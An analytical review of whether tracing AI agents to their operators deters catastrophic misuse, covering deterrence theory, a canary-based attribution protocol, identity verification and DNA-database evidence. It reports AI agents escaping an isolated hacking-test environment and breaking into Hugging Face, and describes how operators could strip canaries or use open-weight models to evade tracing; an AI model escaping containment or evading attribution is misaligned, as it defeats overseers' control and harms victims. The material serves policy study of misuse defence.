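# Deterrence of catastrophic AI misuse through traceability and its limits

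## What deterrence by tracing requires

Deterrence by tracing means discouraging a harmful act by making the actor expect that investigators will find out who did it. In AI policy, the idea concerns AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as browsers, code and online accounts. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that directs it and on whose behalf it acts. An agent's traffic may not identify its operator, so a victim can watch an attack happen without learning who ordered it. Traceability is the degree to which investigators can later link an action to the operator behind it. Attribution is naming who was responsible, with a stated level of confidence. Supporters of traceability hope, among other things, that operators who expect attribution will hold back. The hardest test of that hope is catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of AI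 to kill many people or do large-scale damage through computer systems.

### Who makes the claim

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that attributing an agent's actions to a person or company can build trust and "also disincentivize misuse". They compare this to licence plates, which tie a car to a driver through a registry. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) had proposed identifiers for AI systems in *IDs for AI Systems*, and expected them to help "disincentivize and catch misuse" of telephone and messaging services.

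Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, wants governments to register AI agents so that an injured party knows whom to sue. A government could also revoke the registration of an agent that breaks the law, which would quickly destroy the agent's economic value and so reward lawful conduct. That should work on a business, but someone planning a single attack has no future trade to lose. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that when nobody can identify the user, the AI, its developer or its deployer would have to bear responsibility in some manner "to ensure deterrence", though it concedes that it is unclear how.

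Much of the work on tracing has aims other than deterrence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives traceable identity three functions: letting counterparties check whom they are dealing with, attributing actions afterwards, and supporting intervention when a system malfunctions or causes harm. It does not list deterrence. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues for linking agents to people in negligence cases too, where nobody intended harm. Tracing could therefore be worth keeping even if it failed to deter a would-be mass killer, though it should not then be relied on against that person.

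There is little direct evidence on whether traceability deters catastrophic AI misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether identity schemes for agents will prove effective or practical at scale, and no catastrophic attack by an AI agent has yet directly tested the deterrence claim. Any assessment therefore has to rely on theory and on the record of people who weighed the risk of being caught for other kinds of harm.

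### Punishment, denial and interdiction

Deterrence traditionally means persuading an aggressor not to act because the losses and risks would outweigh the benefits. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), an article on denial strategies, credits Glenn Snyder with the standard division of the concept, made in 1961, into deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial. Punishment deters when the actor expects to suffer for the act, for example through a long prison sentence. Denial deters when the actor expects the act to fail, as when an attacker knows a network is well defended and gives up for that reason.

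Interdiction, unlike deterrence, stops an attack in preparation, whatever the attacker expected. Suppose that an operator prepares an attack using a hosted model, one that a provider runs and whose requests the provider can see. The provider notices the preparations, looks up the account and calls the police, who arrest the operator. Tracing has prevented an attack but deterred nobody, because the operator went ahead believing the attack would work. A list of foiled plots is therefore poor evidence that the prospect of identification deters people, since the plotters on it went ahead despite that prospect.

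In *Deterrence*, a review of research on the subject, the criminologist Daniel Nagin distinguishes deterrence, where the threat of punishment discourages crime, from incapacitation, where offenders cannot commit crimes because they are in prison. Better tracing could reduce crime through incapacitation alone, by putting more repeat offenders in prison. That helps with a shoplifter who steals every week, but it comes too late to stop someone who needs only one successful attack.

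Tracing matters most to punishment, since nobody can punish an attacker without knowing who it was. Denial, through measures such as a vaccine, a patched server or a model's refusal, obstructs an anonymous attacker just as well as a named one. Writing about states, Nye (2017) argues in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* that difficulty in naming the source of a cyberattack does not hinder denial, taboos or entanglement, in which an attacker would damage its own interests along with the victim's. Denial still has limits, since a major military or intelligence agency will get through most defences given time and effort, according to The Strategist's later column *Deterrence in cyberspace*.

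### The attacker's calculation

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed to treat crime as an ordinary choice. On the account of Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that essay, people offend when they expect more from the offence than from any other use of their time and resources. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as

EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

where p is the chance of conviction, Y the income from the offence (psychic income included), f the money equivalent of the punishment, and U the person's utility, the value he or she places on each outcome. Suppose that the person is neutral toward risk, so that utility rises in a straight line with income. The expression then shrinks to Y − p·f, the takings minus the average punishment.

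Two changes fit this to an attack. The takings depend on whether the attack works, and preparing it costs something. And the chance of punishment has two parts, because investigators must first identify the attacker and the authorities must then be able to lay hands on that person. An attack is worthwhile to the attacker when

q·B > C + t·r·S

Here q is the chance of success, B is the value of success to the attacker, and C is the cost of preparing. The chance of being traced, as the attacker perceives it, is t. Legal reach, r, is the chance that the authorities can in practice arrest, sue, sanction or otherwise punish a traced person. S is the attacker's loss if punished.

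For illustration, let q be 0.5, B 100, C 5 and S 200, so that the attacker expects to gain 50. Suppose the police can easily reach the attacker, so r is 0.9. If t is 0.2, the expected cost is 5 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 200, or 41, and the attack goes ahead. If t rises to 0.7, the expected cost rises to 131 and the attacker gives up. Any t above 0.25 would deter this attacker, so better tracing is enough to prevent the attack.

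If the same person lives in a country that will not hand over suspects, and r falls to 0.05, the expected cost at t = 0.7 is 12. Even certain identification raises it only to 15, far short of the gain of 50. With t at 0.7, r would have to exceed about 0.32 for the expected cost to exceed the gain. Better tracing technology cannot raise r to that level, but extradition treaties might.

| Attacker | Expected gain | Expected cost at t = 0.2 | Expected cost at t = 0.7 | Choice |
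|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach (r = 0.9, S = 200) | 50 | 41 | 131 | Attacks at 0.2, gives up at 0.7 |
| Out of reach (r = 0.05, S = 200) | 50 | 7 | 12 | Attacks at both |
| Nothing to lose (S = 0) | 50 | 5 | 5 | Attacks at both |
| Nothing to lose, strong defences (S = 0, q = 0.04) | 4 | 5 | 5 | Gives up at both |
| Wants the credit (S = −50, r = 1) | 50 | −5 | −30 | Attacks, with more to gain at 0.7 |

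When S is zero, changing t or r has no effect on the attacker's decision, but lowering q, the chance of success, still does. If defences cut q to 0.04, the expected gain falls to 4, which is less than the preparation cost of 5, so the attack is no longer worthwhile. This is deterrence by denial, and it works even on people whom punishment can't deter.

The last row of the table covers attackers who want the world to know what they did. For them S is negative, a reward, and better tracing makes the attack more attractive. (The row sets r at 1 because fame needs no arrest. The name is enough.)

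The threat can also fail because B, the value the attacker places on the attack, is too high. S is limited because a person has only one life and one liberty to lose, but B has no upper limit. If B is 500 instead of 100, the expected gain is 250. Even with perfect tracing and perfect reach, the expected cost is only 205, so the attack still goes ahead.

Becker's comparison with other uses of a person's time also raises the problem of displacement, in which the actor shifts to another tool, place or method instead of giving up. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that a user might turn to an open-source model that requires no account. Suppose the attacker in the first row can use such a model, which is less capable but harder to trace, with q at 0.3 and t at 0.1. His expected gain is 30 and his expected cost 23, for a surplus of 7. He prefers the hosted model while t there is 0.2, because its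 surplus is 9. If t there rises to 0.7, he switches to the open-source model. Tracing has not deterred him, but it has lowered the chance of a successful attack from 0.5 to 0.3.

The inequality is a simplification, since people do not think in these numbers and nobody could measure most of them for a real plotter. It is useful because it separates failures of deterrence that look alike from outside. An attack by someone who thought he was untraceable is an argument for better tracing, but an attack by someone who did not care about being traced is not.

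### Certainty, severity and perception

In the inequality, doubling t has the same effect as doubling S, but real offenders do not seem to behave that way. The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued more than 250 years ago that certain punishment deters people better than cruel punishment. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

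Becker reasoned that if certainty deters more than severity does, offenders must on the whole prefer risk. Raising the probability of punishment, p, by one per cent lowers an offender's expected utility in proportion to U(Y) − U(Y − f), where Y is income and f is the punishment. Raising f by one per cent lowers it in proportion to f·U′(Y − f), where U′ is the extra utility from a little more income. The first effect is larger only if utility curves upward, which is how economists define a taste for risk. Someone with that taste would take a one-in-ten chance of ten years in prison over a one-in-five chance of five years, although both average one year.

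Nagin offers a simpler explanation. Arrest by itself brings censure from friends and family and a loss of social and economic standing. These informal penalties can far exceed the formal ones, and they follow the arrest whatever the court later decides. Part of S therefore comes early in the legal process and depends little on the length of the sentence. That part would weigh heavily on a software engineer with a career, but it would probably not trouble someone whose friends and family admire the attack.

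There is fairly strong evidence that increasing the severity of punishment does little to deter crime. Nagin singles out five studies as convincing on the effect of imprisonment. One, by Lee and McCrary, followed individual crime histories in Florida across the eighteenth birthday, when offenders pass to the adult courts and penalties rise sharply. Offending barely changed. Raphael and Ludwig found no apparent effect from much longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia. Helland and Tabarrok did find an effect in California, where people facing 25 years or more for a third serious offence had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than a comparable group, though the cost probably far exceeded the benefit. Nagin concludes that lengthening an already long sentence has little deterrent effect, possibly none. Raising S is not even an option for catastrophic misuse, because mass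 murder already carries the heaviest penalties in law.

In the fifth study, Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski ran a randomised trial of ways to make people pay court-ordered fines. They found that the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail worked very well, an effect they named "the miracle of the cells". The consequence was highly certain in that trial, but as Nagin points out, it also has to be unpleasant to deter people.

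Police presence does reduce crime. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply. When terror alerts increased the number of police around the Mall in Washington, D.C., by roughly half, crime there fell. In Sherman and Weisburd's randomised experiment in Minneapolis, doubling patrols at the places with the most crime reduced total calls about crime by 6 to 13 per cent.

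It is doubtful how much of this applies to tracing. Nagin's review distinguishes between police as sentinels, whose presence discourages people from offending, and police as apprehension agents, who pursue offenders after a crime. Nagin regards the sentinel role as the primary source of deterrence from policing. He finds only limited strong evidence that catching criminals after the event deters others, as distinct from locking up those caught, and he thinks better investigation probably does not raise the risk of arrest by much. An agent identifier would serve this kind of investigation after the event. The Danish episode also suggests that police deter mainly by being present, since fraud, which people commit out of police sight, rose less than robbery when the police were gone. Sending an AI agent against a distant network resembles fraud more than street robbery.

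Investigation may deter so little in ordinary life because it so often fails. If so, a technology that made it succeed nearly every time could change behaviour in a way that marginally better detective work never has. This is consistent with the inequality, in which the attacker within reach was undeterred at every value of t below 0.25 and deterred at every value above it. But the effect would depend on a level of t that few investigators have ever achieved.

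Nagin also treats the certainty of punishment as the product of four probabilities: apprehension, prosecution given apprehension, conviction given prosecution, and a sanction given conviction. Almost all the evidence that certainty deters concerns apprehension, which requires the police to catch the offender as well as identify them. When the offender is local, identification tends to lead to arrest, so studies of ordinary crime have had little reason to separate t from r. But the police can identify the operator of an AI agent and still have no way to arrest them. Criminology therefore supports the deterrent effect of t and r together much more strongly than that of t alone.

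In every case, deterrence depends on what the attacker believes. In surveys, people who think punishment is more likely report less offending or less intention to offend. Small changes in perceived risk may have no effect, though. Hjalmarsson found that young American men put their chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher once they reached the age of criminal majority, but found no convincing evidence that they offended less. Even an excellent tracing system does not raise the perceived t if nobody has heard of it, however many arrests it later produces. A mediocre system may deter well if attackers believe it is effective, until somebody tests it.

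Finally, deterrence by tracing needs a standard of success. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* warns against applying the nuclear model, in which the United States has aimed at total prevention, to online conduct that is more like crime, which governments deter imperfectly and live with. Catastrophic misuse by AI agents resembles online crime in its methods, but its stakes are those of nuclear deterrence. A 13 per cent cut in robbery is a good result for a city, but the same cut in attempts at mass murder would still leave 87 per cent of them.

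### Which term decides for whom

The criminologists studied ordinary offenders, who live within reach of the police, have jobs and families, and gain modestly from the offence. For these people, t is the deciding factor in whether they offend, so a rise in t should visibly change their behaviour.

Criminal hackers have as much to lose, but they may be in a different country from the court that would try them, so whether tracing deters them depends on r. The same is true of state programs, because officials and contractors who attack on a government's orders can expect that government to shield them, even when other states can trace the attack well enough to name them.

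An insider at a weapons laboratory is in the opposite position from the hacker abroad. The employer knows the insider's name and address, r is close to 1, and S is enormous. Deterrence therefore depends on t, that is, on whether the insider believes the material will be traced to the laboratory and then to them.

Sometimes the threat falls on someone other than the attacker. A government that supplies a terrorist group with nuclear material has territory, an army and a leadership to lose, even if the group has nothing. The relevant S is then the supplier's, and t is the chance of tracing the material to its source. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* similarly proposes holding developers or deployers responsible when the user can't be identified.

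An apocalyptic sect is hard to deter because of B. Members who believe that mass death will fulfil a prophecy may value success above anything a court could take from them. They may still fear the police, since a raid before the attack would stop it, but that fear concerns q.

Attackers who expect to die have an S at or near zero, and those who also want to be remembered have a negative S. Neither t nor r can deter them, which leaves only C, the trouble of preparing an attack, and q, the odds that it works.

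## Tracing an AI agent to its operator: a protocol tested in 2026

Fear of identification can deter an operator only if identification is a real prospect. With AI agents, the main obstacle is that the evidence is split between two organisations. The victim has a record of what the agent did, including the accounts it used and the traffic it sent, but that record may not show which company's model was making the decisions, or for which customer. The provider of a hosted model logs each request with the customer's account, but does not see what the agent does with the answers.

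In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) call joining these halves "agent attribution", and they designed and tested a protocol for it. They accept that agents are no more anonymous than human attackers, and that ordinary police work with platform records, payment trails and warrants is enough to solve an individual case. But they worry that agents can produce incidents faster than investigators can reconstruct them one at a time.

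That argument is weaker for catastrophic misuse. Police would have enough investigators after an attack that killed hundreds of people, so a faster search would raise the chance of tracing the agent less than it would for a scam that nobody has time to investigate. Speed would matter most while an attack was still under way.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, removed the intruder and used its own AI tools to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline and identify which credentials the agents had touched. It had much less evidence about who was responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it did not know which model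 had powered the agents, or even whether it was a hosted model or an open-weight one, whose files people can download and run on their own machines.

The agents belonged to OpenAI and had got out of an isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI did not yet know that they had attacked Hugging Face. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, but nobody connected this activity with the news of the attack.

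OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on 20 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside platform, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could change them. Hugging Face had already changed two of them in response to the intrusion into its systems. It had also found the same outside account and one of OpenAI's hostnames during its investigation. The public learnt the next day that the agents were OpenAI's, from the company's announcement and from reports such as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

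Chocron and colleagues use the case to illustrate the gap, because Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic and ask it to step in. The hostname suggests that a victim's records may still contain a useful lead. But the connection was not discovered until a week after the intrusion ended, and the discovery required a matching find by OpenAI.

The circumstances were also unusually favourable. OpenAI was both the provider and the operator, its own systems were under attack from the same agents, and it wanted to know what had happened. If a paying customer had been running the agents, OpenAI might have had no alert to investigate, and Hugging Face would have needed a way to point it to one customer among many.

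### How the protocol works

Suppose an agent is running a romance scam and one of its targets goes to the police. An authority, which could be the police or a platform's abuse team, takes over the target's side of the conversation, sends a reply that contains something distinctive, and notes the time. The agent has to pass the reply to its model in order to answer, so the distinctive content ends up in the provider's logs under the operator's account. Security researchers call this kind of planted signal a canary.

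The authority then sends every participating provider a description of the canary and a narrow window around the noted time. Each provider searches the sessions (continuous runs of exchanges with the model) that were active in that window and ranks the matches. It can then warn the account holder, suspend the account or hand the result to the authority for legal process. Operators do not have to register their agents in advance, and the authority never sees unrelated customers' sessions because each provider runs the search internally.

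The authority can easily reach an agent that answers messages. If the agent breaks into networks and doesn't answer messages, the authority has to estimate where it will go next, for example from the order in which it has been visiting a company's machines. The authority plants the canary there, with a tripwire that records when something reads it. If the estimate is wrong, the agent never reads the canary and the search finds nothing, so the operator isn't caught, but no one else is incriminated.

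The method therefore suits some kinds of catastrophic misuse much better than others. During a long intrusion campaign, the authority has many chances to put content in front of the agent. It has none when someone asks a chatbot for help with a weapon and then works alone, although in that case the provider already has the whole conversation in its logs.

### Exact strings and shared meanings

The simplest canary is an exact string, such as the made-up reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a message to a customer-support agent. The provider searches its logs for an exact match. Any text works if it is long enough to be unique within the window. In principle, investigators could also search for something the agent happened to read, such as an odd file name on the victim's server, if the logs still exist.

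Some operators will try to remove canaries before the model sees them, and an exact string does not survive rewording. To counter this, Chocron and colleagues use semantic canaries, which carry the signal in the meaning, tone or structure of the content. For example, a caller might sound angry and keep returning to one topic, or a web page might combine a certain purpose with a certain layout. Rewording tends to preserve these properties. They are also chosen to be things the agent needs to know, so a scam agent would be less effective if it could no longer tell an angry victim from a trusting one.

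Angry callers are common, however, so this property alone cannot identify anyone, and the protocol uses a combination of properties instead. The authority lists properties that are each fairly common in ordinary content, picks k of them at random and keeps the selection secret from the operator. The provider counts a session as a match if it finds at least m of those k properties in the session.

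A rough calculation shows what the combination achieves. In the hacking tests, the detector found an average of 6.3 out of 28 listed properties in sessions that contained no canaries, a rate of 0.225. If properties occurred independently at that rate, the chance that an innocent session would show at least four of five secret properties would be

5 × 0.225⁴ × 0.775 + 0.225⁵ ≈ 0.01

or about 1 per cent. If one property out of five were enough for a match, the chance would be about 72 per cent. The rate that Chocron and colleagues measured for four out of five was 3.6 per cent, probably in part because some properties tend to occur together.

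### What the tests found

The researchers tested the protocol in three settings. For conversations, they had a language model write 200,000 twelve-turn chats and used a list of 30 writing habits as possible canaries. For web browsing, they put canaries into pages from a 10,000-page sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and compared them with about 200,000 untouched pages. For hacking, they built an agent and gave it fifteen practice websites in an isolated environment, each with a security flaw and a hidden piece of text to recover.

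When nobody interfered, the search for exact strings recovered every reference code in the conversations and every random identifier in the hacking sessions, as long as the string had reached the model. On web pages, ordinary software sometimes strips out text before the model reads it, but each of the eight best visible canaries still got through more than 60 per cent of the time under the harshest ordinary processing.

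Chocron and colleagues also simulated operators who tried to remove semantic canaries. Some knew nothing about the canaries, and others knew the full list of possible properties but not which ones the authority had picked. The table gives the results with five secret canaries.

| Setting | Canaries needed for a match | Found, no interference | Found, operator without the list | Found, operator with the list | Innocent sessions or pages matched |
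|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The protocol works least well in conversations, because a short message expresses each property in few places. Adding canaries helps, and with nine in a conversation the search still found 84.7 per cent of cases when the operator had the list. The interference made the messages more than twice as long and removed over a quarter of their names and numbers. In separate hacking runs, interference cut the agent's success rate from 39 to 17 per cent with six canaries and from 31 to 9 per cent with seven.

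An operator who knew both the list and the matching rule could escape tracing by discarding anything that might contain canaries. At settings that kept the provider's false matches below 1 per cent, the operator would also have to discard 84 per cent of canary-free conversations and 46 per cent of canary-free web pages. In the deterrence formula, an operator who interferes lowers both t, the chance of being traced, and q, the chance that the attack works.

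False matches are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the result against a person. If a million sessions are active in the window, a false-match rate of 1.5 per cent would put 15,000 innocent sessions on the list. Under the strictest settings the researchers report for conversations, which require six canaries out of nine, the rate falls to 0.20 per cent. That would still list 2,000 innocent sessions, and the search would miss about a fifth of the conversations it should find. An authority that could reach the same agent twice, with fresh canaries, would get a much shorter list, though some innocent sessions may have so many common properties that they match both times. Chocron and colleagues present the output as a ranked set of candidates for people to review, and the police would need other evidence before arresting anyone.

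The detection figures may also be somewhat too high, because the web pages and hacking sessions with canaries were longer than those without, which gave the detector more text to analyze. The false-match rate for hacking is based on only 150 sessions. The protocol also assumes that providers keep logs and answer requests honestly. Tracing an attack that uses models from several companies would require all of them to take part.

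Providers would need to advertise the protocol for it to deter anyone. They could do so because the random selection protects the canaries in use even when operators know that providers run such searches. Publishing the list of possible canaries would be unwise, because detection in conversations worked badly against an operator who had the list.

### From an account to a person

Even a perfect search identifies only an account. If the operator opened that account with someone else's passport, or took it over from a legitimate customer, the account will lead investigators to the wrong person.

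With agent identifiers, an agent presents a credential to each service it uses, so a victim already has something to look up when things go wrong. In the 2024 proposal by Chan and colleagues, the identifier belongs to one instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session. It comes with information such as the company running the system, earlier incidents, and links to any agents that created the instance or were created by it.

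Chan and colleagues' main example of an investigation concerns scam calls. An operator's agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps through different providers, and the telephone company stores each sub-agent's identifier with its call records. When victims complain, the police take the identifiers to the providers, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The researchers acknowledge that the police could probably trace the internet addresses instead, so the identifiers might only save them time.

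Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) want hospitals, banks and other critical infrastructure to demand identifiers from every outside agent that contacts them. They ask for a lasting identifier, ideally one the recipient can check cryptographically, a description of the agent, and a registry that can confirm or revoke the credential. The description could cover who authorised the agent, which model it uses and what it has permission to do.

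In their example, a hospital's agent submits claims to an insurer. The agent begins to request a patient's past insurance records as well, which its credential does not allow. The insurer blocks the agent and contacts the hospital, whose security staff discover that an attacker had hijacked it with a malicious prompt. The identifier correctly traced the agent to the hospital, but the hospital was a victim, and the identifier does not reveal who wrote the prompt.

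Stolen and false credentials cause similar problems. Chan and colleagues warn that an attacker's agent could pose as somebody else's, and an innocent user would then have to convince an investigator that the identity system was flawed. They think identifiers should probably never be the only evidence. People could also lend their identifiers to others. Mittelsteadt and colleagues add that sophisticated attackers may keep changing identifiers, and that an agent working through an ordinary web browser may look just like a human visitor. They value identifiers mainly as a source of information for defenders, who could treat a missing or invalid one as a reason to investigate further. Identifiers are most useful when an honest operator's agent goes wrong. The canary protocol, by contrast, can find the account behind an agent that has no identifier.

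The remaining weakness is the link between the account and a real person. Anthropic and OpenAI now verify the identity of customers who want fewer restrictions on security work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, which covers defensive work. They must show a physical government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Organisations supply a legal name, an address and a business registration number. Those that want to run authorised test attacks must also confirm that they do background checks. For the highest tier, which covers systems such as power grids, Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

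Anthropic also requires participants to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. Retention matters for tracing because a provider can search only the logs it has kept.

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Individuals can apply only for its lower tier, Blue, and must be at least 18, verify their identity and register a physical security key. The higher tier, Red, is for approved organisations and is the only tier where OpenAI relaxes the cyber refusals of its Astra models. A physical key makes it harder for a thief to take over a verified account, but it doesn't prove that the documents behind the account were genuine. OpenAI also found a technical fault in its verification process, removed Blue access from the affected individual accounts and asked users to verify again.

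A larger limitation is that these programmes check only people who apply. Both companies offer their general models, with the usual safeguards, to customers in neither programme, and someone planning an attack can try to get round those safeguards from an ordinary account. For people who do apply, a photo ID may deter misuse better than a canary, because they know before they begin that the company has their name.

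### Attackers who run their own models

A serious attacker could avoid being traced this way by downloading an open-weight model and running it on private machines. Investigators would then have no provider to ask and no account or log to search. Chocron and colleagues exclude agents run this way from their protocol, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect most of them to carry no identifier.

The objection applies only when operators run an open-weight model themselves. Companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI run these models for customers, and the protocol covers those companies just as it covers OpenAI or Anthropic. To avoid the protocol, an operator needs suitable hardware and the skill to use it. An operator who rents the hardware still has an account with a cloud company, which could give the police a lead, but the cloud company would not normally have a log of the requests to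 the model.

Chocron and colleagues reply that malicious operators, like everyone else, use hosted models because they are convenient and the strongest available. Past attacks partly support this. A lone operator used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 together to break into several Mexican government bodies. GTG-1002, a suspected Chinese state group, ran its espionage campaign on Claude Code, and intruders at South Korean banks used both hosted and open-weight models.

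Known cases probably overstate the share of attackers who depend on hosted models. Anthropic discovered the group GTG-1002 because it was using Anthropic's own product. If the group had run a model privately, no provider could have noticed, and the victims might never have learnt that an AI agent was involved.

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra, a hosted model, as its first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, and reports that with the right tools and access it can find previously unknown security flaws. But an attacker choosing between a hosted model and an open-weight one has to consider what the hosted model will do despite its safeguards. An attacker blocked by those safeguards can switch to an open-weight model, as Hugging Face's staff did when investigating the intrusion. They submitted the intruder's commands to hosted models for analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked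 the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

There are other signs that open-weight models are already useful for hacking. Hugging Face studied the whole log of the July intrusion and still considered it possible that an open-weight model had carried it out. Chocron and colleagues built a hacking agent on Qwen 3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card, and it solved 46 per cent of its challenges when there were no canaries and no interference. Nine of the fifteen challenges were easy, so the result is a poor guide to what the model could do against a well-defended network.

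The reply holds only until open-weight models become capable enough for a given attack. Hosted models have improved quickly. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which AI systems could barely complete apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023. By spring 2026 the best models completed nearly all of those tasks and up to 73 per cent of expert-level ones. In April 2026 the institute found that two hosted models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, could carry out a simulated 32-step intrusion without human help, though only against a small and weakly defended network.

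These results show how soon hosted models' lead over open-weight models can stop offering protection, though they don't measure the size of that lead. If open-weight models were a full year behind, people could download a model capable of that simulated intrusion by spring 2027. Hosted models might be far more capable by then, but an attacker who needed nothing better would have little reason to use a service that requires an account and logs activity.

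An attacker may switch to an open-weight model well before it matches the hosted one. In the earlier worked example, where the hosted model gives a 0.5 chance of success and a 0.2 chance of being traced, the attacker prefers the open-weight model once its chance of success passes 0.32. The reply is likely to hold longest for attacks on the best-defended targets, where an attacker may need the newest hosted model to have any real chance of success.

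## Ordinary offenders: DNA databases and police action against paid website attacks

DNA databases offer the cleanest test of whether people behave differently once they are easier to trace. A laboratory turns an offender's saliva sample into a profile, which the police compare with DNA from crime scenes. Someone on the database can become a suspect even when there are no witnesses or other leads. Registration raises t, the chance of being traced, without changing the punishment or the reach of the courts. Nagin found little strong evidence that catching criminals after the event deters other people, but the research on DNA databases suggests that better detection can at least deter people who know they are on file.

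### Prisoners released before and after a change in the law

Every US state had a DNA database by 1999, but many at first covered only sex offenders or violent offenders, and the states then added other crimes one category at a time. Doleac (2017), in *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime*, used these expansions as a natural experiment, comparing men in seven states who left prison in the year before an expansion with men who left in the year after. The courts had fixed the release dates at sentencing, and the two groups' records predicted almost the same rate of reoffending.

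Violent offenders released after an expansion were about 42 percentage points more likely to have to give a DNA sample and 1.9 points less likely to have a new conviction within five years. The 1.9-point fall understates the effect of giving a sample, because the law changed the requirement for fewer than half of the men. Dividing 1.9 by 0.42 gives a fall of 4.5 points for the men it did affect. This is a reduction of 17 per cent, since 27 per cent of violent offenders released before an expansion had a new conviction within five years.

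For property offenders, the fall was 2.4 percentage points, or 6 per cent, and only marginally significant. This estimate halved when Doleac adjusted for the month of release, while the estimate for violent offenders grew. The clearest falls were among men convicted of robbery or larceny, at about 20 per cent for each group. Doleac found no effect among men convicted of murder, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large one.

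Fewer convictions need not mean less crime, and more convictions need not mean more. A new conviction requires the man to offend again and the authorities to catch and convict him:

P(new conviction) = P(offends again) × P(conviction if he offends again)

Registration should lower the chance that a man reoffends and raise the chance that he is convicted if he does. Suppose it cut reoffending from 50 to 40 per cent and raised the chance of conviction for those who reoffend from 50 to 60 per cent. The share of men with a new conviction would fall only from 25 to 24 per cent, even though a fifth of those who would have reoffended did not. For this reason, Doleac treats the 17 per cent fall as a lower bound on deterrence. Imprisonment is unlikely to explain the fall, because Doleac counted whether a man had any new conviction, and a prison sentence for that conviction could only prevent later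 ones.

In an earlier draft of the research, Doleac (2012) found that violent offenders with a DNA profile were more likely to return to prison than similar men without one, and inferred that better detection outweighed deterrence. The result changed direction in the published article, so the estimate for individual offenders needs support from other evidence.

Some of that support comes from total reported crime, which includes many crimes that the police never solve. Doleac studied state crime rates from 2000 to 2010. States with more crime also collect more profiles, so a simple comparison would make databases look useless or harmful. To avoid this, Doleac predicted the size of each database from the dates of the legal changes and the state's conviction and prison figures for 1999. On this estimate, the growth of the average database cut violent crime by 7 to 45 per cent and property crime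 by 5 to 35 per cent. The ranges are wide, and burglary on its own did not fall significantly. The share of crimes that led to an arrest didn't change significantly, which Doleac takes as further evidence that the databases worked by deterrence.

Doleac estimated that DNA profiling prevented one serious offence for under $600, compared with about $7,600 for longer sentences and at least $26,300 for more police officers.

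### Denmark's 2005 reform

A sudden change in Danish law allowed a better test. Until May 2005, the police could add suspects to the DNA database only in the most serious cases, and only when DNA was essential to the investigation. The reform let them add anyone charged with an offence that carried a maximum sentence of 18 months or more, which extended the database to burglary and simple assault. The share of charged men added to it rose from 4 per cent in May to almost 40 per cent in October.

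Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021) studied the reform in *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders*. They used nearly 67,000 charges against men aged 18 to 30 from the two years on either side of it, leaving out the summer of 2005, when the police were slow to apply the new rules. Registration cut the chance of a conviction for a new crime within one year by 6.5 percentage points, a 42 per cent fall from a baseline of about 15 per cent.

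Over three years the difference was 4.7 percentage points from a baseline of 37.5 per cent, and was only marginally significant. Some of the narrowing may have occurred because men who had avoided registration the first time could be added to the database when they reoffended, which made the two groups more alike.

Anker and colleagues could also separate deterrence from detection, because Danish records give the dates of both the crime and the charge. Police can expect DNA analysis to take about four weeks, so a charge brought within three weeks of the crime is very unlikely to result from a database match. If registered men receive fewer of these fast charges, they are probably committing fewer crimes. Their probability of a conviction after a fast charge fell by 43 per cent in the first year. Convictions after slower charges hardly changed, as one would expect if the men committed fewer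 crimes but the police solved a larger share of them.

From these two effects, Anker and colleagues calculated how strongly crime responds to the chance of detection. Over three years, they estimated that a registered man committed 0.523 fewer crimes than the 1.633 he would otherwise have committed, a drop of 32 per cent. The database also led the police to detect 0.077 more crimes per man. As a share of the 1.633 crimes, this raised the detection rate by 4.7 points. The police already solved 39.9 per cent of such crimes, so the rate rose by about 12 per cent of its previous level. Dividing one change by the other gives the elasticity:

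−32% ÷ 12% ≈ −2.7

In other words, a 1 per cent increase in the chance of detection reduced crime by about 2.7 per cent.

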